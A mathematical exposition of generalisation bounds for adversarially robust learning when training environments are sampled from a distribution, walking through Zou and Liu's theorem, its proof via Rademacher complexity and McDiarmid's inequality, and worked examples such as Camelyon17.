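# Generalisation bounds for adversarial learning across training environments sampled from a distribution

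## The learning problem: sampled environments and perturbed inputs

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. In adversarial learning across environments, the new data come from an environment that contributed nothing to training, such as a different hospital or camera, and someone may have altered each input slightly to cause a mistake. The main assumption is that all environments, old and new, are independent draws from a single probability distribution. Under that assumption, Zou and Liu proved in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Out-of-distribution Generalization Models* (2023) that, with high probability, the average error under attack on new environments is at most the training error under attack plus some additional terms. Some of these terms depend on the richness of the model class, and others shrink as the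 numbers of training environments and examples grow.

Tumour detection is a good running example. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of data sets for testing models on data unlike their training data, includes Camelyon17. Each input is a small square patch from a microscope slide of lymph node tissue, and the label records whether the patch contains tumour. The patches come from five hospitals. Earlier work on similar data suggests that the hospitals differ mainly in how they stain their slides. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports 302,436 training patches from 30 slides at three hospitals, and 85,054 test patches from ten slides at a hospital absent from training.

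Now suppose that someone can tamper with the images at the new hospital, which is technically feasible. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) describes a procedure that builds up a single subtle noise pattern step by step, intended to work on many images and against many models. Even without an attacker, the large pretrained models now common in pathology are fragile under realistic image changes and in unseen domains, according to *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026). Methods designed to cope with new environments offer little protection by themselves. Zou and Liu found that several lost nearly all their accuracy under attack.

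### Environments, attacks and average risk

An *environment* D is a probability distribution over pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is its label. If the data come from several hospitals, for example, each hospital is one environment. Two environments may differ in the inputs they produce, in how labels relate to inputs, or in both. Many papers call an environment a "domain".

The learner picks a hypothesis h from a class H of functions that map inputs to predicted labels. The loss ℓ(h(x), y) lies between 0 and a constant U. For the 0–1 loss, which counts mistakes, U = 1.

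The *perturbation set* B(x) contains every input that an attacker may substitute for x. In their experiments on photographs, Zou and Liu let the attacker shift each colour value by at most ε = 4/255, or four steps on the usual 256-level scale. The *adversarial error* of h in environment D is then

$$R^B_D(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sup_{x'\in B(x)} \ell(h(x'), y)\Big].$$

If B(x) contains only x, this quantity is the ordinary error. The supremum is inside the expectation, so the attacker knows h and picks the worst replacement for each example separately. Adding a single noise pattern to every image is a weaker attack, and it cannot cause more error than this quantity as long as each perturbed image stays within B(x). The label y stays fixed while x changes, which only makes sense if B(x) is small enough that no permitted change alters the true label. For example, an attacker who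 could paint tumour cells into a healthy patch would change the correct label.

The *prior* p is a probability distribution over environments. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with anyone's beliefs about hypotheses, and some authors, among them Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, prefer "meta-distribution". Averaging over it gives the quantity that the theory tries to bound, the *average adversarial risk*:

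$$L^B_p(h) = \mathbb{E}_{D\sim p}\big[R^B_D(h)\big].$$

Average adversarial risk can obscure high error in some environments. If half the hospitals have an adversarial error of 0.1 and the other half 0.5, the average is 0.3, which matches neither group.

The training data arise in two stages:

1. Nature draws t environments D₁, …, D_t independently from p.
2. From each D_i, the learner receives n independent examples.

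For Camelyon17, t = 3 and n is about 100,000. Zou and Liu assume n is the same in every environment for simplicity, and note that a more careful analysis can drop this assumption. A test example is also drawn in two steps, first a new environment from p and then one example from that environment. Benchmarks usually test on many examples from one held-out environment. The expected result is the same, but 85,054 patches from one hospital are only one draw from p, so such a test gives a noisy estimate of the average over environments.

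The learner can compute the adversarial error on the pooled training data,

$$\hat L^B(h) = \frac{1}{tn}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ \sup_{x'\in B(x_{ij})}\ell(h(x'), y_{ij}),$$

where (x_ij, y_ij) is the j-th example from the i-th environment. These tn examples are not tn independent draws from the population of hospitals, because examples from one hospital share its stain. Let n grow without limit while t stays at three, and the learner ends up knowing three hospitals perfectly and every other hospital only by analogy.

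### Where the model came from

Two-stage sampling predates its use against attacks. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000), Baxter put a probability distribution over learning tasks, drew several tasks from it, and then drew several examples of each. Unlike the learner here, Baxter's chose a whole hypothesis class to suit future tasks, and could then train on labelled examples of each new task. Confusingly, Baxter calls the distribution over tasks, p, the "environment".

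Blanchard, Lee and Scott, in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (2011), studied the case where the new task has no labels. They were motivated by flow cytometry, which measures the properties of individual cells in a blood sample. Every patient's cells follow a somewhat different distribution. Experts had already sorted the cells of past patients by type, and the aim was to sort a new patient's cells automatically. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues write in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2021) that this was, to their knowledge, the first study of the problem, and that Muandet and colleagues named it "domain generalization" in 2013. It differs from domain adaptation, where the learner has one fixed target and usually has unlabelled data from it during training.

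In the 2011 model, Blanchard, Lee and Scott let the predictor use all the unlabelled inputs from a new patient to adjust to that patient. Zou and Liu's later model omits this adjustment and gives the predictor h only the single input x. The omission would have made little difference in the 2011 experiment, which used ten patients for training and 25 for testing. The adjusting method misclassified 2.29 per cent of test cells, against 2.32 per cent for one classifier trained on the pooled data.

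Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, analysed the sampled-environment model for general hypothesis classes, without attacks. The following year, Zou and Liu replaced the ordinary error with adversarial error.

### Other meanings of "adversarial"

Here the adversary alters inputs. The word "adversary" has two other uses in work on new environments, and titles rarely make clear which one applies.

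In a domain-adversarial network, engineers train two networks against each other, with no attacker involved. A classifier identifies the domain of an input from its features, and training rewards a feature extractor when the classifier fails. *ArcGen* (2025) describes the purpose as learning features that do not vary between domains. For tissue patches, that would mean features with no trace of the stain. Zou and Liu's second algorithm borrows this two-network design and trains it on perturbed inputs, so one method can be adversarial in both senses.

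In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) let an adversary choose the environments. Their concern is that models trained at data-rich research hospitals will be used in rural clinics, whose patients differ. They assume no prior p and no similarity between the observed populations and the new one. No learner can then guarantee a low error, since the observed populations might all be identical and the new one quite different. Their learner therefore aims only to do about as well on the new population as the worst hypothesis that has a small error on every observed population. They do not perturb the inputs. Zou and Liu instead draw environments at random from p and let an attacker perturb the inputs. A very unusual hospital can still be drawn, but it affects the average only in proportion to its probability under p. If rural clinics do not come from the same p as the research hospitals,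 Zou and Liu's guarantee does not cover them.

### From training error to true risk

The obvious way to learn is to choose the hypothesis with the lowest adversarial error on the pooled training data. This is *adversarial empirical risk minimisation*, or AERM:

$$\hat h \in \arg\min_{h\in H} \hat L^B(h).$$

The *excess risk* of AERM is the average adversarial risk of ĥ minus that of h*, the hypothesis in H with the lowest average adversarial risk.

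AERM is an idealisation, because nobody can compute the supremum or the minimum exactly for a neural network. During training, Zou and Liu approximate the attacker with ten steps of projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input in a direction that raises the loss while keeping the input inside B(x). This approximate attack can miss the worst input, so the training error it gives may be lower than the one in the definition, but never higher.

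A more basic problem with trusting the training error is that AERM uses the training data to choose its hypothesis. The training error is an unbiased estimate of the true risk for a hypothesis fixed in advance, but not for one chosen this way. Suppose 1,000 hypotheses guess at random, independently of one another, on ten training examples. Each has a probability of 1/1,024 of getting all ten right. The chance that at least one does so is about 62 per cent, and AERM will then select a hypothesis with a training error of zero and a true error of one half.

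*Uniform convergence* rules this out. It holds when, with probability at least 1 − δ, the training error and the true risk differ by at most some small γ for every hypothesis in H at once. Baxter makes the point for ordinary learning that it then no longer matters how the learner arrived at its choice. For AERM in particular,

$$L^B_p(\hat h) \le \hat L^B(\hat h) + \gamma \le \hat L^B(h^*) + \gamma \le L^B_p(h^*) + 2\gamma,$$

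where the middle step holds because ĥ has the lowest training error. So the excess risk is at most 2γ. The price is that γ has to cover even hypotheses that no training run would ever select.

How large must γ be? That depends largely on how well the class can fit noise, which *Rademacher complexity* measures. Take a class G of functions and a sample z₁, …, z_m. Toss a fair coin for each point to get a sign σ_i of +1 or −1, find the function in G that correlates best with those signs, and average over all possible tosses:

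$$\mathcal{R}_m(G) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_{g\in G}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma_i\, g(z_i)\Big].$$

This is the *empirical* version, for one given sample. Averaging it over samples gives the population version. The complexity is zero for a class with a single function and 1/2 for a class that can produce every pattern of zeros and ones on the sample. Here G is the *robust loss class*, which contains, for each h in H, the function that maps (x, y) to the worst loss over B(x).

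Suppose there are two examples, one at x = 0 with label −1 and the other at x = 1 with label +1. Each hypothesis has a threshold θ and predicts +1 for inputs at or above it and −1 for inputs below. The attacker may move each input by up to 0.6. The first example then has loss 1 exactly when θ ≤ 0.6, and the second exactly when θ > 0.4. The possible loss patterns are therefore (1, 0) for θ ≤ 0.4, (1, 1) for 0.4 < θ ≤ 0.6, and (0, 1) for θ > 0.6.

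| Signs | Pattern (1, 0) | Pattern (1, 1) | Pattern (0, 1) | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| +, − | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| −, + | −1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| −, − | −1/2 | −1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |

The average of the last column is 3/8. Without the attacker, the patterns are (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1), and the same calculation also gives 3/8. The attack therefore doesn't change the complexity, although it raises the lowest achievable training error from zero to one half. The two complexities are equal only because of the numbers chosen here. With a radius of exactly 0.5, the complexity under attack falls to 1/4. Li and colleagues note that the complexity of linear classifiers with bounded weights typically shrinks like 1/√m as the sample grows.

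Rademacher complexity controls the largest gap between true risk and training error *on average* over possible training sets. A learner has only one training set, so the proofs also need to show that the gap on that set is unlikely to be far above its average. *McDiarmid's inequality* does this. Let f be a function of m independent random variables, and suppose that changing the i-th variable alone can change f by at most c_i. Then for any s > 0,

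$$P\big(f - \mathbb{E}f \ge s\big) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2s^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i^2}\right).$$

When every c_i equals U/m, setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for s gives a deviation of

$$s = U\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Zou and Liu use the inequality at both stages of sampling. At the first stage, replacing one training environment changes an average over environments by at most U/t, so m = t. At the second stage, replacing one example changes the pooled average by at most U/(tn), so m = tn. For Camelyon17, with the 0–1 loss and δ = 0.05, the deviation is about 0.71 at the first stage and 0.002 at the second.

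A margin of 0.71 is close to useless for an error that cannot exceed 1. *WILDS* also has a data set of Amazon reviews in which each reviewer is an environment, and with its 5,008 training reviewers the first-stage deviation falls to 0.017. The second-stage figure for the hospitals is probably too small, because McDiarmid's inequality requires independent variables and patches cut from the same slide resemble one another. If the 30 slides are the independent units and carry equal weight, that deviation is about 0.22.

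## The upper bound on average adversarial risk and its proof

Zou and Liu use Rademacher complexity and McDiarmid's inequality twice each, first for the sampling of environments and then for the sampling of examples. The result is their Theorem 3.1. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and U. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis h in H satisfies

$$L^B_p(h)\ \le\ \hat L^B(h)+2\mathcal{R}_t(G)+2\mathcal{R}_{tn}(G)+3U\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2t}}+3U\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2tn}}.$$

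G is the robust loss class. The probability is over both stages of sampling, so δ accounts for unlucky draws of both hospitals and patches.

### The terms of the bound

The training error L̂ᴮ(h) is the only term on the right that depends on h, so by minimising the training error, AERM also minimises the bound over the hypothesis class.

The *example-level complexity* ℛ_tn(G) is the Rademacher complexity of the robust loss class on all tn training examples. It accounts for overfitting to individual patches.

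The *environment-level complexity* ℛ_t(G) is the same quantity computed on only t examples, one from each environment. For Camelyon17, these can be the first patch from each of the three hospitals, or any other three chosen without regard to what the patches look like. This term accounts for overfitting to the particular hospitals. It is usually much larger than ℛ_tn(G), because matching three random signs is far easier than matching 302,436. Both terms typically shrink like one over the square root of the number of examples. For deep networks, Xiao and Sun (2024) prove upper bounds under attack in *Bridging the Gap* that match the best known bounds without attack.

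The two square-root terms are *confidence terms*, which allow for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. The environment-level term depends on t and the example-level term on tn, so the example-level term is smaller by a factor of exactly √n.

Since the bound holds for all hypotheses at once, the loss in the theorem need not be the training loss. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is unbounded, so the theorem does not cover it. An engineer can still train with cross-entropy and then apply the theorem to the 0–1 loss of the finished model.

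### From the prior to the sampled environments

The proof goes through an intermediate quantity, the average adversarial error over the t environments in the training sample:

$$\bar L^B(h)=\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}R^B_{D_i}(h).$$

A learner with unlimited data from each training hospital would know this number exactly. It splits the gap between true risk and training error into an environment gap and an example gap:

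$$L^B_p(h)-\hat L^B(h)=\big[L^B_p(h)-\bar L^B(h)\big]+\big[\bar L^B(h)-\hat L^B(h)\big].$$

Let Φ be the largest environment gap and Ψ the largest example gap, each taken over all h in H. The largest value of a sum is at most the sum of the largest values, so a bound on Φ plus a bound on Ψ gives an upper bound on the sum of the two gaps for every hypothesis in H.

Start with Φ, which is a function of the t independent environments. Replacing one of them moves the average error of every hypothesis by at most U/t, so Φ also moves by at most U/t. McDiarmid's inequality with failure probability δ/4 then gives

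$$\Phi\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[\Phi]+U\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2t}}.$$

Sutherland (2024) proves McDiarmid's inequality in the lecture notes *Rademacher Complexity* by revealing the variables one at a time. Revealing the i-th variable shifts the function's expected value within an interval of length at most c_i, and Hoeffding's lemma bounds the probability that these shifts add up to a large one. The variables must be independent, but they may have different distributions, which the second half of the upper bound's proof relies on.

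It remains to bound the average E[Φ]. The device for this is *symmetrisation*. Draw a second set of environments S₁, …, S_t from p, independent of the first. No learner ever sees them, and they exist only for the sake of the proof. The true risk of h is the expected value of its average error on this second set, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi]=\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\sup_{h}\mathbb{E}_{S}\,\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}\big(R^B_{S_i}(h)-R^B_{D_i}(h)\big)\Big]\le\mathbb{E}_{D,S}\Big[\sup_{h}\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}\big(R^B_{S_i}(h)-R^B_{D_i}(h)\big)\Big].$$

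The right side is at least as large as the left because h can be chosen separately for each second set, whereas the left uses a single hypothesis for the average over all second sets.

Now S_i and D_i come from the same distribution, so swapping them changes nothing about the probabilities. But a swap flips the sign of the i-th difference. Toss a fair coin for each i to decide whether to swap, which amounts to multiplying the i-th difference by a random sign σ_i. The expected value stays the same. Splitting the supremum into one part for S and one for D, which have equal expectations, leaves

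$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi]\ \le\ 2\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h}\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}\sigma_i R^B_{D_i}(h)\Big].$$

This is already a Rademacher complexity, but its "data points" are whole environments. Nobody can compute it from a training set, since R_{D_i}(h) is an expectation over an unknown distribution. So the proof replaces each environment with one example drawn from it. Write z for an example (x, y) and g_h(z) for the worst loss of h over the perturbation set of x, so that the adversarial error in D_i is the expected value of g_h(z_i) with z_i drawn from D_i. Then

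$$\sup_{h}\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}\sigma_i\,\mathbb{E}_{z_i\sim D_i}\big[g_h(z_i)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{z_1,\dots,z_t}\Big[\sup_{h}\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}\sigma_i\,g_h(z_i)\Big].$$

As before, this holds because moving a supremum inside an expectation can only increase the result, for which Zou and Liu cite Jensen's inequality. Averaging the right-hand side over signs and environments gives the expected value of ℛ_t(G), so E[Φ] ≤ 2E[ℛ_t(G)]. Moving the supremum inside loses the benefit of averaging over many examples within an environment, which can make the bound much looser than necessary.

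One more application of McDiarmid's inequality replaces the expected complexity with the complexity on the examples at hand. Changing one of the t examples moves ℛ_t(G) by at most U/t, so with failure probability δ/4

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{R}_t(G)]\ \le\ \mathcal{R}_t(G)+U\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2t}}.$$

This deviation enters the bound on Φ twice, because of the factor 2 in front of the complexity. Together with the deviation of Φ itself, that makes three, which is where the 3U comes from:

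$$\Phi\ \le\ 2\mathcal{R}_t(G)+3U\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2t}}.$$

### From the sampled environments to the data

For the example gap Ψ, we hold the environments D₁, …, D_t fixed. The tn examples are then independent draws, n from each D_i, though not all from the same distribution.

The argument then runs as before on a finer scale. Changing one example moves the pooled training error by at most U/(tn), so Ψ exceeds its expected value by more than U√(ln(4/δ)/2tn) with probability at most δ/4. For symmetrisation, each example z_ij gets a partner drawn from the same environment D_i, so a swap again leaves all probabilities unchanged. There are now tn random signs, one per example, and the result is E[Ψ] ≤ 2E[ℛ_tn(G)]. No replacement of environments by examples is necessary this time. A last application of McDiarmid's inequality passes from the expected complexity to the observed one, and

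$$\Psi\ \le\ 2\mathcal{R}_{tn}(G)+3U\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2tn}}.$$

This holds with the same probability whichever environments came up, so it also holds when they are random.

Each of Φ, ℛ_t(G), Ψ and ℛ_tn(G) has probability at most δ/4 of being far from its expected value, so the probability that at least one of them is far from it is at most δ. Adding the bounds on Φ and Ψ completes the proof.

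### Where the attack enters

The only property of g_h that the proof uses is that its values lie in [0, U]. Taking the worst loss over a perturbation set keeps the loss in that range. The proof also works for any other class of functions with values in [0, U] in place of G. The perturbation set can be a ball, a set of rotations or anything else, and the proof makes no assumption about the network or about how labels relate to inputs in different environments.

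So the attack affects the gap between training error and true risk only through the two complexities. Doubling the radius ε doesn't change either confidence term. It usually raises the training error, and it may or may not raise the complexities. In the threshold example with two data points, an attack of radius 0.6 raised the lowest training error from zero to one half and left the complexity at 3/8.

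This makes the theorem very general, but we can't conclude much from it alone about whether robustness is harder to learn than ordinary accuracy. That depends on the complexity of the robust loss class, which we have to work out separately for each kind of model.

Projected gradient descent can understate the training error, which makes the right-hand side of the inequality too small. Using a guaranteed upper limit on each worst-case loss instead would keep the inequality valid but give a larger training error.

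### The excess risk of AERM

Corollary 3.2 of Zou and Liu compares the AERM hypothesis ĥ with h*, the best hypothesis in the class. Their proof begins with the identity

$$L^B_p(\hat h)-L^B_p(h^*)=\big[L^B_p(\hat h)-\hat L^B(\hat h)\big]+\big[\hat L^B(\hat h)-\hat L^B(h^*)\big]+\big[\hat L^B(h^*)-L^B_p(h^*)\big].$$

As in the earlier uniform convergence argument, the middle bracket is at most zero, so the excess risk is at most twice the largest absolute gap between risk and training error.

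Theorem 3.1 only limits how far the risk can lie *above* the training error. The same argument with the signs reversed limits how far it can lie below. Giving each direction a failure probability of δ/2 turns ln(4/δ) into ln(8/δ), and doubling the result gives

$$L^B_p(\hat h)\ \le\ L^B_p(h^*)+4\mathcal{R}_t(G)+4\mathcal{R}_{tn}(G)+6U\sqrt{\frac{\ln(8/\delta)}{2t}}+6U\sqrt{\frac{\ln(8/\delta)}{2tn}}.$$

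The published corollary has 3U where the bound here has 6U. It doubles the coefficients on the complexity terms from 2 to 4 but leaves those on the confidence terms unchanged, which looks like a slip. With U = 1 and δ = 0.05, reducing the environment-level confidence term to 0.1 takes about 2,280 environments with 3U and about 9,140 with 6U.

The published statement is still true, but it needs a different proof, which is tighter in two places. Sutherland points out one of these in the ordinary setting with a single distribution. The hypothesis h* does not depend on the training data, so its training error is an average of independent terms and no bound over the whole class is needed. Hoeffding's inequality, which is McDiarmid's for plain averages, bounds the last bracket of the identity with a single U in each confidence term and no complexity term.

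The other saving is in the concentration of the complexity. Changing one example moves ℛ_t(G) by at most U/(2t), which is half of what the proof above allowed. To see why, fix the signs of all the other examples and let A(h) be their contribution to the sum for hypothesis h. Averaging over the one remaining sign gives

$$\tfrac12\Big(\sup_h\,[A(h)+g_h(z)]+\sup_h\,[A(h)-g_h(z)]\Big).$$

This is at least sup A(h), since an average of suprema is at least the supremum of the average. It is also at most sup A(h) + U/2, since g_h(z) lies between 0 and U. Whatever z is, the value stays in an interval of length U/2, and dividing by t gives the claim. The 3U in Theorem 3.1 therefore drops to 2U. Adding one U for h*, and dividing δ among six events, yields

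$$L^B_p(\hat h)\ \le\ L^B_p(h^*)+2\mathcal{R}_t(G)+2\mathcal{R}_{tn}(G)+3U\sqrt{\frac{\ln(6/\delta)}{2t}}+3U\sqrt{\frac{\ln(6/\delta)}{2tn}}.$$

Complexities are never negative, so this implies the corollary as published and improves on it, with half the complexity.

If the complexity on m examples is at most C/√m for some constant C, then every term in the bound on the excess risk is at most a constant divided by √t, and the bound shrinks at a rate of O(1/√t). Halving it takes about four times as many environments. More examples from the same environments reduce only the terms that contain tn, so the bound levels off at a value determined by t. Zou and Liu consider this rate slow and derive a separate bound for few environments, which replaces the dependence on t with a measure of distance between environments.

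The risk can also remain high when the excess risk vanishes. AERM's risk approaches that of the best hypothesis in the class, which is still high if every hypothesis in the class is vulnerable to attack.

### The size of the confidence terms

Take the 0–1 loss, so U = 1, with δ = 0.05 and five training environments of 2,000 examples each. The environment-level confidence term in Theorem 3.1 is

$$3\sqrt{\frac{\ln 80}{10}}\approx 1.99.$$

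An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, and it would be even with zero training error and a single hypothesis in the class. The example-level term is only about 0.04. Collecting a million examples from each environment would make that term negligible but would not reduce the 1.99.

| Environments, with 2,000 examples in each | Environment-level term | Example-level term |
|---|---|---|
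| 5 | 1.99 | 0.044 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.010 |
| 1,972 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

The environment-level term falls below 1 at 20 environments and reaches 0.1 at about 1,970. It is about 2.56 for Camelyon17, which has three training hospitals, and 0.06 for the Amazon data, which have 5,008 reviewers. Of these examples, only the Amazon reviews have enough environments for the theorem to give an informative bound.

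Some of this is slack in the proof. Replacing 3U with 2U reduces the term for five environments to 1.32, and 877 environments are then enough to bring it down to 0.1. But much of it is unavoidable. A hypothesis fixed before anyone sees data might be always wrong in 45 per cent of environments and always right in the rest. The chance that it is right in all five randomly sampled environments is 0.55⁵, or just over 5 per cent. So no bound that assumes only independent sampling and holds with 95 per cent probability can guarantee an average risk below 0.45 when a hypothesis makes no errors in five environments.

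The complexity terms increase the bound further. If a class can produce every pattern of robust successes and failures on five examples, one from each environment, then ℛ_t(G) is 1/2 and the term 2ℛ_t(G) alone equals 1. A large neural network can presumably do this easily.

### The same bound without attacks

Theorem 3.1 closely resembles a bound that Li and colleagues proved the year before for ordinary error in the same sampling model. Their proof follows the same two steps, including the replacement of each environment by a single example. For a loss between 0 and 1, their bound is the training error plus twice a complexity on t examples, twice a complexity on tn examples, and the confidence terms 3√(ln(2/δ)/2t) and 3√(ln(2/δ)/2tn). Their proof allows for four failures of probability δ/2 each, or 2δ in all. If the bound is restated for a total of δ, the logarithm becomes ln(4/δ), and the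 confidence terms are the same as those of Zou and Liu with U = 1.

The only substantive difference between the two bounds is the class whose complexity they measure. Li and colleagues assume that the loss changes no faster than the prediction does, which lets them use the complexity of the hypothesis class H itself, by Talagrand's contraction lemma, which Sutherland proves in the same notes. The lemma works one example at a time and requires the loss to depend only on the prediction at that example's input. Under attack, the loss depends on the predictions at every point of B(x), so the lemma no longer applies directly. Theorem 3.1 therefore keeps the complexity of the whole robust loss class.

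The group later rewrote the paper under a new title and changed the upper bound. The May 2024 version, *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues, 2022), first bounds the *expected* largest gap. The bound is twice the expected complexity on tn examples plus twice the complexity on whole environments, the quantity that appears in the proof above just before examples replace environments. This bound is correct and slightly sharper than Li and colleagues' bound. Gouk and colleagues state it for covariate shift, where inputs differ between environments but labels depend on inputs in the same way, although the proof does not use that assumption.

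They then give a version meant to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. In the present notation, with ℛ_t^(j) for the complexity on the j-th example from every environment, it is

$$L_p(h)\ \le\ \hat L(h)+2\mathcal{R}_{tn}+\frac2n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathcal{R}_t^{(j)}+5\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2tn}}.$$

The environment-level confidence term has disappeared, which makes the bound wrong. Without it, the complexities are the only allowance for having as few as five environments, provided each has plenty of data. A class with one hypothesis, h, gives a counterexample. Suppose half of all environments contain only inputs that h labels correctly, and the other half only inputs that h labels incorrectly. The average risk is then exactly 0.5, and all the complexities are zero. With five environments, 2,000 examples in each and δ = 0.05, the remaining term is about 0.07. Half the time, h is wrong in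 at most two of the five environments, so the training error is at most 0.4 and the bound on the average risk is at most 0.47. The bound therefore fails 50 per cent of the time, although it should fail no more than 5 per cent of the time.

The error arises in two places. When Gouk and colleagues pass from expected values to high probability, they account for random variation in the examples but not in the environments sampled. They also apply McDiarmid's inequality to the averaged complexity as if all tn examples were independent, which is true only when the environments are fixed. Treating each environment, together with all its examples, as a single random variable corrects the error. Replacing one environment and its examples can change the averaged complexity by as much as 1/(2t). When n is large, this is far more than the 1/(tn) they allow for, and it brings back a confidence term of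 order 1/√t.

Their theorem on excess risk survives, because it rests only on the expected version. Averaged over training sets, the excess risk of ordinary empirical risk minimisation is at most the two complexity terms, with no confidence terms at all. The reason is that the training error of the best hypothesis is, on average, equal to its risk. Since the argument works for any bounded loss, it carries over to attacks with g_h in place of the ordinary loss:

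$$\mathbb{E}\big[L^B_p(\hat h)\big]-L^B_p(h^*)\ \le\ 2\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{R}_t(G)]+2\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{R}_{tn}(G)].$$

This describes the average over many possible draws of hospitals. Someone who has one particular set of five hospitals still needs the confidence terms.

Wang and colleagues restate the faulty version as the existing theory and object that it does not separate the effect of new environments from the effect of new examples. Their own bound, which also leaves out attacks, has a separate environment-level confidence term proportional to √((C − 1)/K) · √(ln(2/δ)/t). Here C measures how much any environment can differ from the average environment and equals 1 when all are identical, while K is a lower limit on the curvature of the space in which the network represents its inputs. In their analysis, which also makes assumptions about the loss, replacing one environment changes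 the largest gap by at most (2/t)√(2(C − 1)/K).

A bounded loss already gives an environment-level term with a limit of U/t, so geometry isn't needed to get one, but it can lower the constant. For U = 1, the geometric limit is smaller exactly when C − 1 < K/8, that is, when environments are very similar or the curvature is high. The dependence on t is 1/√t either way.

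## Rademacher complexity of robust loss classes

Zou and Liu's bound contains the complexity of the robust loss class G twice, once on t examples and once on tn. Both values follow from a bound on ℛ_m(G) for any number of examples m. Most work on this quantity concerns a single distribution, where overfitting under attack is already severe. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) describes a network that withstood attack on about 96 per cent of its training images but only 47 per cent of its test images. The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs.

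### Why contraction fails under attack

When the labels are −1 and +1, the sign of a real-valued function f can serve as the predicted label. The *margin* y f(x), where y is the true label, is positive when the prediction is correct. The *ramp loss* is 1 for margins of zero or less, falls linearly to 0 at a margin of γ, and stays at 0 for larger margins. It is never below the 0–1 loss, so an upper bound on the average ramp loss also bounds the error rate.

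Without an attack, the ramp loss changes at most 1/γ times as fast as f(x) does, so by Talagrand's contraction lemma the complexity of the losses is at most 1/γ times the complexity of the functions f. Under attack, the lemma doesn't apply directly, because two functions that agree on every training input can have completely different robust losses. The complexity of the functions on those inputs therefore doesn't bound the complexity of the losses.

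With two labels, part of the argument survives. The ramp loss never rises with the margin, so the attacker maximises the loss by minimising the margin:

$$\sup_{x'\in B(x)}\phi\big(y f(x')\big)=\phi\Big(\inf_{x'\in B(x)} y f(x')\Big),$$

where φ is the ramp loss. Let F be the class of functions f, and let Fᴮ be the class of *worst margins*, the functions that map (x, y) to the infimum on the right. The loss depends on a single number per example again, so contraction gives

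$$\mathcal{R}_m(G)\le\frac1\gamma\,\mathcal{R}_m(F^B).$$

It remains to compare ℛ_m(Fᴮ) with ℛ_m(F), and the answer depends on the class and on the attack.

### The linear case

Let f(x) = w·x, where x has d coordinates and the weight vector w has Euclidean length ‖w‖₂ at most W. In an ℓ∞ attack of radius ε, the attacker may change each coordinate by up to ε. A change of δ_j in coordinate j changes the margin by y w_j δ_j, which is at least −ε|w_j|, and the attacker can reach this minimum in every coordinate at once. The worst margin is therefore

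$$\inf_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\,w\cdot x' \;=\; y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_1,$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. So the attack subtracts the same penalty, ε‖w‖₁, from the margin of every example. Putting this into the definition of Rademacher complexity gives

$$\mathcal{R}_m(F^B)=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\sup_{\|w\|_2\le W}\big[w\cdot u-\varepsilon v\|w\|_1\big],\qquad u=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_i y_i x_i,\quad v=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_i.$$

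The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so we can bound the w·u and −εv‖w‖₁ terms separately. The first contributes exactly ℛ_m(F), because multiplying a random sign by a fixed label gives another random sign. The supremum of the second is 0 when v ≥ 0, attained at w = 0. When v < 0, it is ε|v|W√d, because ‖w‖₁ is at most W√d under the limit on ‖w‖₂, and w reaches this value when all its weights have the same absolute value.

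Since v is as likely to be negative as positive, the average contribution is εW√d · E|v|/2. The average of v² is 1/m, so E|v| is at most 1/√m, and

$$\mathcal{R}_m(F^B)\le\mathcal{R}_m(F)+\frac{\varepsilon W\sqrt d}{2\sqrt m}.$$

Yin and colleagues prove this bound with an added term of εW√d/√m. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) reduces that term by half.

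### The matching lower bound

Yin and colleagues also prove that the added term is unavoidable for worst margins. For some constant c between 0 and 1,

$$\mathcal{R}_m(F^B)\ge\max\Big\{\mathcal{R}_m(F),\;c\,\frac{\varepsilon W\sqrt d}{\sqrt m}\Big\}.$$

Their proof has a gap. It replaces the supremum over w with a closed formula, but this formula gives only an upper bound when the penalty outweighs some coordinate of u. With a single training example at x = 0.1, one coordinate and ε = 1, the formula gives W, while the true complexity is 0.55W. The theorem still holds, as Awasthi and colleagues prove by a different method.

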